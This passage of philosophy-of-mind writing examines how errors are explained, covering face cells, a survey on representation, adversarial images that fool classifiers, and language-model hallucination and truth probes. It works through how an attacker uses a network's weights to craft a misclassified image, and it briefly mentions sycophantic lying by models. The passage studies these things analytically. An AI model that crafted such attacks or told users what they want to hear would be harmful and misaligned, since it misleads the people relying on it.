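Heemskerk bases a defence of content on this difference. He accepts Egan's two conditions for including content in the theory proper. Content must be essential, so that scientists distinguish internal states partly by their contents and changing the content changes the system itself. It must also be naturalistic, so it cannot depend on what is convenient to communicate. He then argues that the content in a well-known study of face recognition meets both conditions.

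In that study, Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) recorded from single cells in macaques that were looking at faces. They had marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs and used how the faces varied to define 25 dimensions of shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 dimensions covered appearance, such as skin texture and colour. Each face can then be described by a list of 50 numbers. Each cell has an axis, which is also a list of 50 numbers, and its response depends on the dot product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other and adding up the results. Using only about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at with high accuracy.

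With one dimension for shape and one for appearance, a face might be (3, 2). A cell with the axis (1, 0) gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, and a cell with the axis (0, 1) gives 2. Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same function, the dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content, with the first representing shape and the second appearance. They cannot be using location either, because they found both kinds in the same patches of the brain.

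Egan has a good reply, which is that the two cells compute different functions because they give different values for the same face. Heemskerk partly anticipates this and answers that the numbers in an axis come from the cell's observed responses to features of faces, not from a mathematical principle. But those responses are causal facts, as is the connection between the first number in the list and the shape of a face, and Egan already includes such facts in the theory proper.

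To show that a change of content would change the system itself, Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat like mannequins' but each begins to emit its own sound, and that the shape cells come to respond to the sounds. The animal then either can no longer recognize faces or recognizes them in a new way, so the system has changed in both cases. However, the cells have also acquired new inputs, which means the mechanism has changed along with the content. The example therefore does not test Egan's claim, because her argument concerns physical duplicates, such as Visua and its counterpart on Twin Earth.

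Heemskerk has a stronger case on the second condition. Imagine a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, while the cells that receive its signals treat anything above 50 as 50. An experimenter could use the neuron to tell blue from green, but the animal could not. Heemskerk concludes that a state can represent only what the system can both pick up and decode. This limits the possible contents without appealing to anyone's interests. He draws three principles from the case to help philosophers find studies in which content belongs to the theory. The researchers should have a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode. They should describe the content in technical terms, as Chang and Tsao do for shape but not for *face*, which Heemskerk accepts is only a gloss. The representations should also serve an ability that connects the system to the outside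 world, such as recognizing faces.

The more closely we tie content to what a system can distinguish, the fewer of its failures are misrepresentations. Heemskerk, for example, allows that a toad may be able to decode only the presence of little black dots. In that case, as on Neander's theory, a toad that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly, and we have to explain its failure to feed by facts about its surroundings, as Egan would. Content of this kind could still explain a failure that begins with noise, for example if a shape cell fires as if a face were wider than it is and the monkey mistakes that face for another.

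### What researchers call a misrepresentation

These arguments assume that scientists explain failures by misrepresentation. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed scientists and philosophers, recruiting them through 14,338 emails and advertisements on blogs, mailing lists and social media. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each read descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of faces or other things, then rated six statements about the response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Two statements were causal (that the brain was responding to the stimulus or processing it), one was that it carried information about the stimulus, and three were that it represented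 the stimulus, identified it or was about it.

A large majority in all three fields agreed that cognition involves representations. But when the neuroscientists and psychologists considered a particular brain response, they readily accepted the causal statements about it and on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the stimulus. It made little difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole area. Telling them that a larger network used the response had no detectable effect on whether they called it a representation. Psychologists were more willing to call the response a representation if the area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses.

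The last description concerned a brain area that normally responds to faces but on one occasion responded to a house. On average, both neuroscientists and psychologists leaned towards disagreeing that the brain had made an error, contrary to Favela and Machery's prediction. Philosophers were less reluctant to call it an error. Favela and Machery suggest that the scientists' concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish a representation from a natural sign, such as smoke, which can't be false. They propose that scientists reform the concept or give it up.

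The finding is harder to interpret because the choice among the six statements accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers in the study of errors, compared with about a fifth in the first three studies. The scientists were therefore almost as unwilling to call the response an error in causal terms as in representational ones. They may have doubted that a single stray response is a mistake of any kind, whatever they think about representation. A neuroscientist who expects noisy cells to occasionally fire at the wrong moment could easily answer this way.

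In a commentary with the same title, Richmond (2023) objects to the proposal to reform or abandon the concept of representation. The survey asked scientists to sort brain responses into representations and other things, but a concept can be useful in science without being used to sort things. Engineers, for example, use fluid mechanics to model traffic but would probably not say that traffic is a fluid. Richmond suggests finding out what the concept contributes by studying what scientists can predict or generalize once they have described a system in representational terms.

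Egan explained the survey's results in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a discussion with Favela, Machery and others hosted by Middlebrooks (2025). She thinks neuroscientists are mainly interested in causes and correlations. Talk of representations connects that work to abilities such as seeing and grasping, but she thinks they care little about a state's accuracy for its own sake. In line with this explanation, the neuroscientist John Krakauer observed that researchers rarely say a sensor in a muscle represents the muscle's position, but call the same kind of correlation a representation when they find it in the prefrontal cortex.

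Machery disagreed, arguing that neuroscientists who build Bayesian models of colour perception or illusions do assess accuracy, both of individual steps and of the final result. He also argued that if researchers used "represents" just to mean "correlates with", they should have been as comfortable with it in the survey as with the causal terms. The survey gives Egan some support, since it suggests that scientists can describe a stray response without treating it as a misrepresentation. But it is also awkward for her, because on her account the gloss exists partly so that theorists can say when a state is mistaken, and most of these theorists declined to say so.

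### Images that fool a classifier

Facchin argues that for at least one kind of failure, we need cognitive content to explain it even though we know the mathematics completely. His example is the adversarial image, a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it with high confidence. The original and the altered picture usually look the same to a person, and changing one pixel is sometimes enough to cause the error. Christian Szegedy and colleagues published the best-known early report in 2013.

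A single unit shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose it receives the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and multiplies each by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. If the total is positive the label is "cat", and if it is negative the label is "dog". A picture of a dog gives a total of −5. Now someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Nobody would notice the difference, but each of the 10,000 pixels adds 0.001 to the total, so it rises by 10, to 5, and the label changes to "cat". If each pixel had changed by the same amount in a random direction, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.1. Real classifiers have many layers, but an attacker who knows the weights can still calculate which way to change each pixel.

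Facchin first argues that the mathematics did not predict these errors, because they surprised researchers who knew exactly what their networks computed. Their surprise shows less than he thinks, since someone can know all the rules of chess and still be surprised by a checkmate that follows from them. Attackers find adversarial images by calculating with the network's own function, and can predict the wrong label before they run the network on the altered image.

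Facchin's second argument is better. An image that fools one network often fools another in the same way, even if the second has a different number of layers or different weights. If mathematical content explained the error, Facchin reasons, the same error should go with the same or similar mathematical contents, but here networks with different contents make the same error. Egan can reply by distinguishing the function a network computes from the numbers it stores. A device that doubles its input and then multiplies by 6 computes the same function as one that triples it and then multiplies by 4. Two networks with different weights can likewise compute nearly the same function from images to labels, including for altered images. But then we need to know why separately trained networks give such similar labels to images that were in none of their training sets.

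Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which Facchin discusses. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. If y is 1 for one label and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when, on average,

y · f(x) > 0,

so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after someone makes the most damaging small change to each image. Their hypothesis is that ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. Networks rely on them because they help, and people do not notice them.

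They tested this by training networks on pictures with labels that look wrong. For instance, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". In one version of the experiment, they altered and relabelled the pictures in each of the ten categories to match the next category, so that to a person every label in the new training set was wrong. They trained a new network only on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. It got about 44% right, where guessing would give 10%. When they chose the new labels at random, the figure was about 63%. What the new network learned from the altered dogs therefore helped it recognize real cats.

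The errors transfer because separately trained networks pick up the same subtle patterns in the photographs. An attacker who adds the patterns typical of cats to a picture of a dog will fool them all. For a deflationist, the link between these patterns and cats is a fact about the network's normal environment, so it belongs in the ecological component. The attacker breaks that link, which produces a mismatch. Facchin doubts that the ecological component can help, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the errors also transfer between networks with different training sets. But the two sets in their experiment were halves of one collection of handwritten digits, so they would have shared any subtle patterns.

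Facchin also argues that this explanation relies indirectly on cognitive content. He takes the definition of a feature to be a mathematical version of the everyday idea of representing a property of an object, and he notes that people decide which changes count as small. But the definition refers only to images, labels and numbers. Human judgement is part of the task because developers want the network to label pictures as people would. If the task were to sort pictures by their subtle patterns, "cat" would be the right label for the altered picture of a dog.

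The other explanation that Facchin discusses comes from Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019). They showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess which label a machine would choose, and people did well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks fail to distinguish looking like something from appearing to really be that thing. A plush toy may look like a tiger, but nobody thinks it is one. This explanation uses cognitive content, but we can also describe the difference between people and networks by what each can output. A person can answer both "What does this look like?" and "What is it?", while a classifier has a single set of labels for both questions. This restates their suggestion without cognitive content, but it doesn't explain why the network picks one resemblance over another. The subtle patterns may explain that.

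Facchin says that people are normally immune to these images, except perhaps under time pressure. He has in mind a 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, who showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and found that the alterations made them choose the wrong category more often. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found a weaker effect without the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither looked anything like a cat, but people chose the version that would make a network more likely to answer "cat" more often than chance. People are much harder to fool than networks, but they differ only in degree.

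The account by Ilyas and colleagues has not settled the matter. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some adversarial images fool a network without containing any patterns that another network could learn from. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that the subtle patterns are of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image. In 2025 Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued that the cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so that a small change to one feature disturbs others. These proposals differ on how much of the failure is due to the photographs and how much to the networks. If superposition is the main cause, the deflationist will have to look for the explanation in the structures that compute the function. Egan counts those structures as part of the theory proper too.

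## Language-model hallucination described as a mismatch

An image classifier that labels a dog "cat" picks from a short list of labels that its developers wrote. A language model, by contrast, can produce any text, and some of that text is false. To apply Egan's account of error to a language model, we need to know what function the model computes and for what task.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

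p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁).

To write something, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Developers begin by training the model on an enormous collection of text, a stage known as pretraining. They adjust its weights to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as they can:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)].

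Here x is a text drawn from the training collection and E is the average. Suppose the words "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" occur ten times in the collection, followed eight times by "visible" and twice by "invisible". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 at this point, using natural logarithms, and no other probabilities would give a lower loss. The wall is not visible from the Moon, but a model that gave the correct word, "invisible", a probability of 0.99 and "visible" 0.01 would have a higher loss of 3.69.

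After further training, called post-training, a language model still computes probabilities for the next token, but they no longer estimate how the training text would continue. During post-training, people or automatic checks score the model's responses, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a common method, reinforcement learning, through which models learn to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

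*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. His birthday is in autumn. The computation need not have gone wrong, because a program that samples from a probability distribution will naturally produce different dates. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and those answers come from the same weights and arithmetic.

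### Three gaps

An output can be false because the model does not match its training text, because the text does not match the world, or because post-training rewards something other than what the user wants.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate a poor match with the training text using a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but the model predicts the next word in both from "out of" alone. If it gives "her" a probability of q and "his" a probability of 1 − q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q about the woman and q about the man, so its average error rate is one half whatever q is. The six brightness values that could come from a box or a shadow posed the same problem for vision. Modern models use far more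 of the preceding text, but they too can lack what a task needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3, possibly because models receive words as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters.

The Great Wall example shows that training text can differ from the facts. A model that matched its training text perfectly would call the wall visible eight times out of ten, so a closer match would not correct the error. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training removes some errors of this kind, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

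Post-training can also create a mismatch between what it rewards and what a user wants. Suppose a model is asked for Kalai's birthday, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A date picked at random has an expected score of 1/365, so the training favours guessing. But someone who wants to send Kalai a birthday card would rather have no date than a wrong one.

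These gaps can overlap. If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, we could call the text an incomplete record of the world. Kalai and colleagues instead treat the text as a finite sample from a larger body of true text, so in their analysis the model fails to match that larger body.

Only some of these failures are mismatches in Egan's sense. A mismatch requires that the same function be enough for the task in the normal environment. The trigram model's function is not enough for writing grammatical English in any environment, so its failure is a design error. A chatbot that gets capital cities right but invents birthdays is a better candidate for a mismatch, provided its normal environment consists of questions whose answers recur in the training text. But people ask chatbots about obscure matters every day. If the normal environment includes those questions, the function was never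 enough for the task, and the invented birthday is also a design error.

### One biography and two readers

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same request for a short biography of the lighthouse engineer Ilse Varga. One is a novelist who made up the name, and the other is an archivist who found it on an old plan. Both get the same reply, that Varga was born in Trieste in 1871, built eleven lighthouses and drowned while inspecting the last. None of this is true of the woman who signed the plan.

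The same biography gives the novelist what she wanted and the archivist a false record. The model and the request are also the same, so whether the reply succeeds depends only on the task. The relevant interests are those of the people using the text, not those of a theorist explaining the model. In this respect the biography is closer to Dennett's coin machine in Panama than to the frog, whose content, for Egan, depends on the biologist's question.

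Kalai and colleagues make an exception for fiction when they say that post-training should prevent confident falsehoods. But their formal definition of an error depends only on the request and the response. They acknowledge that this leaves out hidden context, as when someone asks about phones and means landlines. For the same reason, either both copies of the Varga biography count as errors under their definition or neither does.

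Philosophers disagree about what the frog's state represents, but the sentence "Varga was born in Trieste" already has a meaning in English, which neither the developers nor any theorist chose. The archivist's copy is false because of what its sentences mean and where the engineer was born. A chatbot's output therefore doesn't need a gloss to give it content, whether or not the states inside the model do.

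### Ground truth without belief

Computer scientists who study hallucination mathematically define it without mentioning beliefs or internal states. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a trained model as a function h from input strings to output strings. They compare it with a ground-truth function f, which supplies the only correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training on examples of f, there is some input s for which

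h(s) ≠ f(s).

Xu and colleagues prove that for any computable model there is some f, the function that gives the correct answers, with respect to which the model hallucinates. Their proof adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They list the model's states at every stage of training and all possible questions, then construct f so that it disagrees with state 0 on question 0, with state 1 on question 1, and so on. Every state is then wrong at least once, and a variant of the construction makes each state wrong on infinitely many questions. They infer that no amount of data and no clever prompt can eliminate hallucination. They exempt models that consult an outside database, because these get information about f that is not in the training examples. They also exempt a model that never answers, but any model that answers some unseen questions will, they write, hallucinate "in some formal world".

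The ground truth that the diagonal argument constructs may be of no interest to anyone. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that does not hallucinate. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Asked for 3 + 8, it gives 11. If we apply the diagonal argument to this system, we get a ground truth on which some of its answers are wrong, perhaps one on which 3 + 8 is 12. "Addition" on that ground truth is a well-defined function, like Kripke's quus, but nobody would use it to judge whether a calculator's answers are correct.

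Xu and colleagues also name useful tasks that existing models cannot always perform, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40, there are more than a trillion strings. A model that stopped halfway would be hallucinating under their definition, though most people would simply call its list incomplete.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains any practical failure. They replace the single correct output with a set of acceptable outputs, F₀(s), and ask how likely a hallucination is when inputs S arrive at random from some distribution:

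HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S)).

Even if infinitely many errors are possible, their total probability can be very small. For example, if each positive whole number i is drawn with probability (1/2)ⁱ, the infinitely many numbers above 20 together come up, on average, less than once in a million draws.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training procedure can, with high probability, bring HP as close to zero as we like, whatever the ground truth. The proof requires enough training examples, drawn from the same distribution as the later questions and each with an acceptable answer. Its procedure only stores each question with its answer and repeats that answer when the question recurs. This works because very long questions are rare and, with enough data, the training set will already contain nearly every shorter question that anyone is likely to ask.

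For an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula requires more than 27²¹, or about 10³⁰, training examples. They show that a requirement on this scale is unavoidable unless we assume something about the structure of language, and they do not recommend the procedure for actual use. Their reply shows that the diagonal argument does not explain why chatbots make mistakes, but it gives us no reason to expect few mistakes from a chatbot trained on a realistic amount of text.

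### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues ask which errors we should expect after realistic pretraining, even if the training text contains no falsehoods. They extend Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which found a lower limit on hallucination for models that predict text well.

The argument starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Mix valid texts and random errors in equal proportions, and use the model as a judge: a text passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of texts it misjudges err_iiv ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). Then the share of the model's own output that is wrong satisfies

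err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| with how often such texts occur in the body of text it learned from. The two frequencies should be close after pretraining, because if they differed, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss.

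Take someone whose birthday is missing from the training text. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the model has learned only that the answer should be a date, and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below 1/364, so as a judge the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges half of an equal mixture of right and wrong dates. Here δ is 0, and the lower limit is

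2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 = 0.9945.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.9973, slightly above the limit.

Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing to estimate how often people will ask about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Suppose a collection mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two other people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next mention will be of somebody new is two in ten. The model may well have memorized the two birthdays it saw once. Its errors come from the people it never saw, and the single mentions only indicate how common such people are.

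For N training examples, of which a share sr concern facts that appear exactly once, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With 100 million birthday examples, 20 million of them about people who appear once, and perfect calibration, the lower limit on the error rate is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. Some calibrated model would provably be wrong no more than about 20.1% of the time in this case, so the lower limit could not be raised much. With a million examples, the limit falls to about 8% because the third term is much larger.

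The theorem assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, that there is one way to write it, and that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Birthdays nearly fit these assumptions, but capital cities do not. Nearly all capitals appear many times in the training text, so the minimum hallucination rate for them is practically zero. Publications are also usually mentioned repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing book and article references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in *Nature*, suggest that a neural network may simply be a less reliable store of titles than a database. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but it means that rare facts explain only some hallucinations.

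A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Its δ is close to 1 because that response is rare in the training text, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on its error rate. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, those that have only been pretrained. They reprint charts of GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Before it, for example, roughly 70% of the answers to which the model gave a probability of 70% were right. Post-training can therefore make the theorem's bound uninformative for a model, but the model will hallucinate less only if the training encourages it to abstain.

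### Tests that favour a guess

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0, then answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The same answer would be worth giving if the penalty were 1.

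Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that this misidentifies the cause. A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, has to produce a next token, so they conclude that it cannot withhold an answer and that incentives affect only the style of its output. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and they accept that a model can learn to produce it. Their real objection is that the model cannot tell when it should, because it has nothing that amounts to knowledge.

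We can check whether models abstain on the right questions without settling what knowledge is. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), researchers gave models credit for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Random abstention would have reduced right and wrong answers by the same proportion.

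### How often models are wrong

The *Nature* paper includes a similar comparison for four models from the second half of 2025. Kalai and colleagues asked each model every SimpleQA question twice and had it judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The table shows the percentage of questions with each result, calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

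| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave about a seventh fewer right answers and two thirds fewer wrong ones. The check works well for facts the model has never seen, because two random guesses at a birthday agree only one time in 365. It would do little to catch the error about the Great Wall, since a model that gives "visible" a probability of 0.8 will produce it twice in a row 64% of the time. All four models got fewer questions right with the check, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

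Figures for newer models are harder to compare. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Since these cannot both be shares of all the questions, the second must apply only to those the model failed to answer correctly, which would make wrong answers less than 39% of the total. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the blog post *GPT-6 Astra Review* reports a fall from 12.2% to 4.2%. This second-hand figure does not show that Astra makes a tenth as many errors as GPT-5 did on SimpleQA, because a rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

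The error rate also depends on what is counted. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-5.2 on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A long response makes many claims, any of which may be wrong. The first figure is more useful to someone checking a single date, while someone forwarding a whole report to a client needs the second.

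Web search can reduce errors by adding the missing fact to the text that the model continues. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced errors, although the SimpleQA experiment doesn't compare models with and without it. They point out that a test that rewards guessing still does so when a search finds nothing, and that search may not help a model count letters. Search also won't help much with the Great Wall if the pages it finds repeat the same story.

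### Who supplies the ground truth

All these definitions and rates take the right answers as given. Suzuki and colleagues say that we will never fully know the set of acceptable outputs, and they set aside the fact that it changes over time. A model trained only on text from before 2006 would give nine as the number of planets orbiting the Sun. That answer became wrong in August 2006, when astronomers adopted a definition that excludes Pluto, although neither the model nor the solar system had changed.

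Another AI model with web access judged GPT-5.2's answers. Language models also grade four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, so a confident wrong answer may occasionally pass as correct. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that a separate program, the Licensing Oracle, prevented all false answers in their experiments. It checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails. The result therefore depends on the quality of the store, and whoever compiles it also decides what the system may say.

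This freedom has limits, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn no matter who writes the test, just as a frog that snaps at nothing is in error under every reasonable assignment of content. The choice of standard matters more for lucky guesses and for cases like the number of planets or the Varga biography. If DeepSeek-V3 had happened to produce the right date, Kalai and colleagues would count the answer as valid, but researchers who define a hallucination as a statement without a basis in the training data or the prompt would still count it as a hallucination. Egan's two ways of describing misrepresentation similarly lead to different verdicts on the ant whose wrong vector became correct because of a gust of wind.

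Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out how serious an error is. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. We can include the seriousness of errors in the task description if someone is willing to specify it.

Describing a hallucination as a mismatch cannot easily account for what information the model had available. Two models might give the same wrong date for Kalai's birthday, even though the date never appeared in one model's training text and appeared many times in the other's. The second model gives the correct date when the question is worded differently. Calling both errors mismatches does not distinguish them, because the outputs are identical and fail the user in the same way. A developer would want to distinguish them because adding the date to the training text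 could help the first model, but the second model's training text already included it.

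## What experiments inside language models show about their errors

Four language models could each write "The capital of Australia is Sydney" for a different reason, although the capital is Canberra. The table gives a possible cause for each model and the answers we might expect if we asked it for the capital 30 times.

| Cause | How the model comes to write "Sydney" | Likely answers to 30 requests |
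|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Its training text never names the capital but often mentions Sydney | Several different cities |
| Learned falsehood | Its training text usually calls Sydney the capital | Sydney almost every time |
| Failed recall | Its training text named Canberra often enough, but this question still leads to "Sydney" | Mostly Sydney, sometimes Canberra |
| Pretence | It normally answers "Canberra", but someone has told it to play a bad quiz contestant | Wrong cities until someone removes the instruction |

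Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps to identify missing information, such as an unknown birthday. It is less useful for identifying failed recall, since a model that never answers "Canberra" in 30 attempts looks just like one that has learned a falsehood. To tell the causes apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers its units pass on while it processes a text.

### Reading an answer's truth from the activations

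A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. To make a truth probe, they collect statements that they know to be true or false, run the language model on each one, and record the activations at one layer of the network and one token of the text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then turns the total, t, into a probability:

P(true) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

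Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the language model's. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the probe's weights were 1 and −2. Activations of 3 and 0.5 would give a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while activations of 1 and 1.5 would give −2 and 0.12. After training, the researchers test the probe on statements it was not trained on. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that the score depends on the choice of probe and its data as well as on the model.

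Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They used two versions each of two small models, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, and ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and film reviews. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On trivia questions put to one of the Mistral models, a probe that read the last token of the response scored 0.71. A probe that read the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, scored 0.85. The best method that used only output probabilities scored 0.75.

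A probe that read the end of the question scored 0.76 before the model had written anything, when there was no false statement for the activations to represent. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. A truth probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard the question is.

They also asked each trivia question 30 times, sorted the errors by their pattern, and used further probes to predict the pattern from the activations for a single answer. Across the four models, the probes identified questions that would produce more than ten different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The activations can therefore be used to separate missing information from other causes of error fairly well, but they are much less useful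 for detecting a learned falsehood. This would make sense if a model processes a falsehood it has seen many times in much the same way as a fact.

The most relevant experiment for failed recall used a probe to choose among the model's 30 answers to a question. If a model wrote "Sydney" 22 times, "Canberra" five times and "Melbourne" three times, a majority vote would pick Sydney, but the probe might score Canberra highest. With the same Mistral model, choosing by probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, including questions the model usually, but not always, got wrong. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

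A realist about content could say that the model represented Canberra as the right answer and failed to act on it. A deflationist would say that the model's activations differ when it writes "Canberra" and when it writes "Sydney", and that the difference correlates with being right on questions of this kind. The researchers' labels determined which difference the probe was trained to detect. The experiment does not favour either description, because Orgad and colleagues did not change the activations to test whether the model itself responds to that difference.

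### Truth, or something that usually goes with it

A probe that detects truth should work on any subject. When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets, most scored above 0.5. However, they also counted a probe as successful if it reliably scored wrong answers above right ones, and the output probabilities alone usually did about as well as the probes. Probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, for example from one set of factual questions to another.

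Earlier probes had failed a more basic test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two methods using LLaMA 30b. One, from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, trained a classifier on sentences labelled true or false. The classifier did poorly when the sentences were changed in simple ways, such as by adding "not". A probe that classifies "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true should also classify "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as false. If it doesn't, that suggests it learned something other than truth.

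The other method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It looks for a probe that treats a sentence and its negation consistently. If p₁ is the probability that the probe gives to a sentence and p₂ the probability that it gives to the negation, training tries to minimize

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that tracked truth might give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.1 and its negation 0.9, for a total of 0² + 0.1² = 0.01. A probe that tracked what people commonly say might give 0.9 and 0.1, for the same total. Training would not favor the first probe over the second, so this method could not reliably expose a learned falsehood. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that, for conceptual reasons, both methods would probably fail even if language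 models had beliefs.

Newer probes do better, but only under some conditions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, probes trained on any one of five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, also worked on the other four. They missed sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all of these types of data, including sycophantic lying, did well on each, so the activations contain a pattern that correlates with truth across these tests, even if a probe trained on one type may not find it. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in models that had only been pretrained, which suggests that post-training helped separate them.

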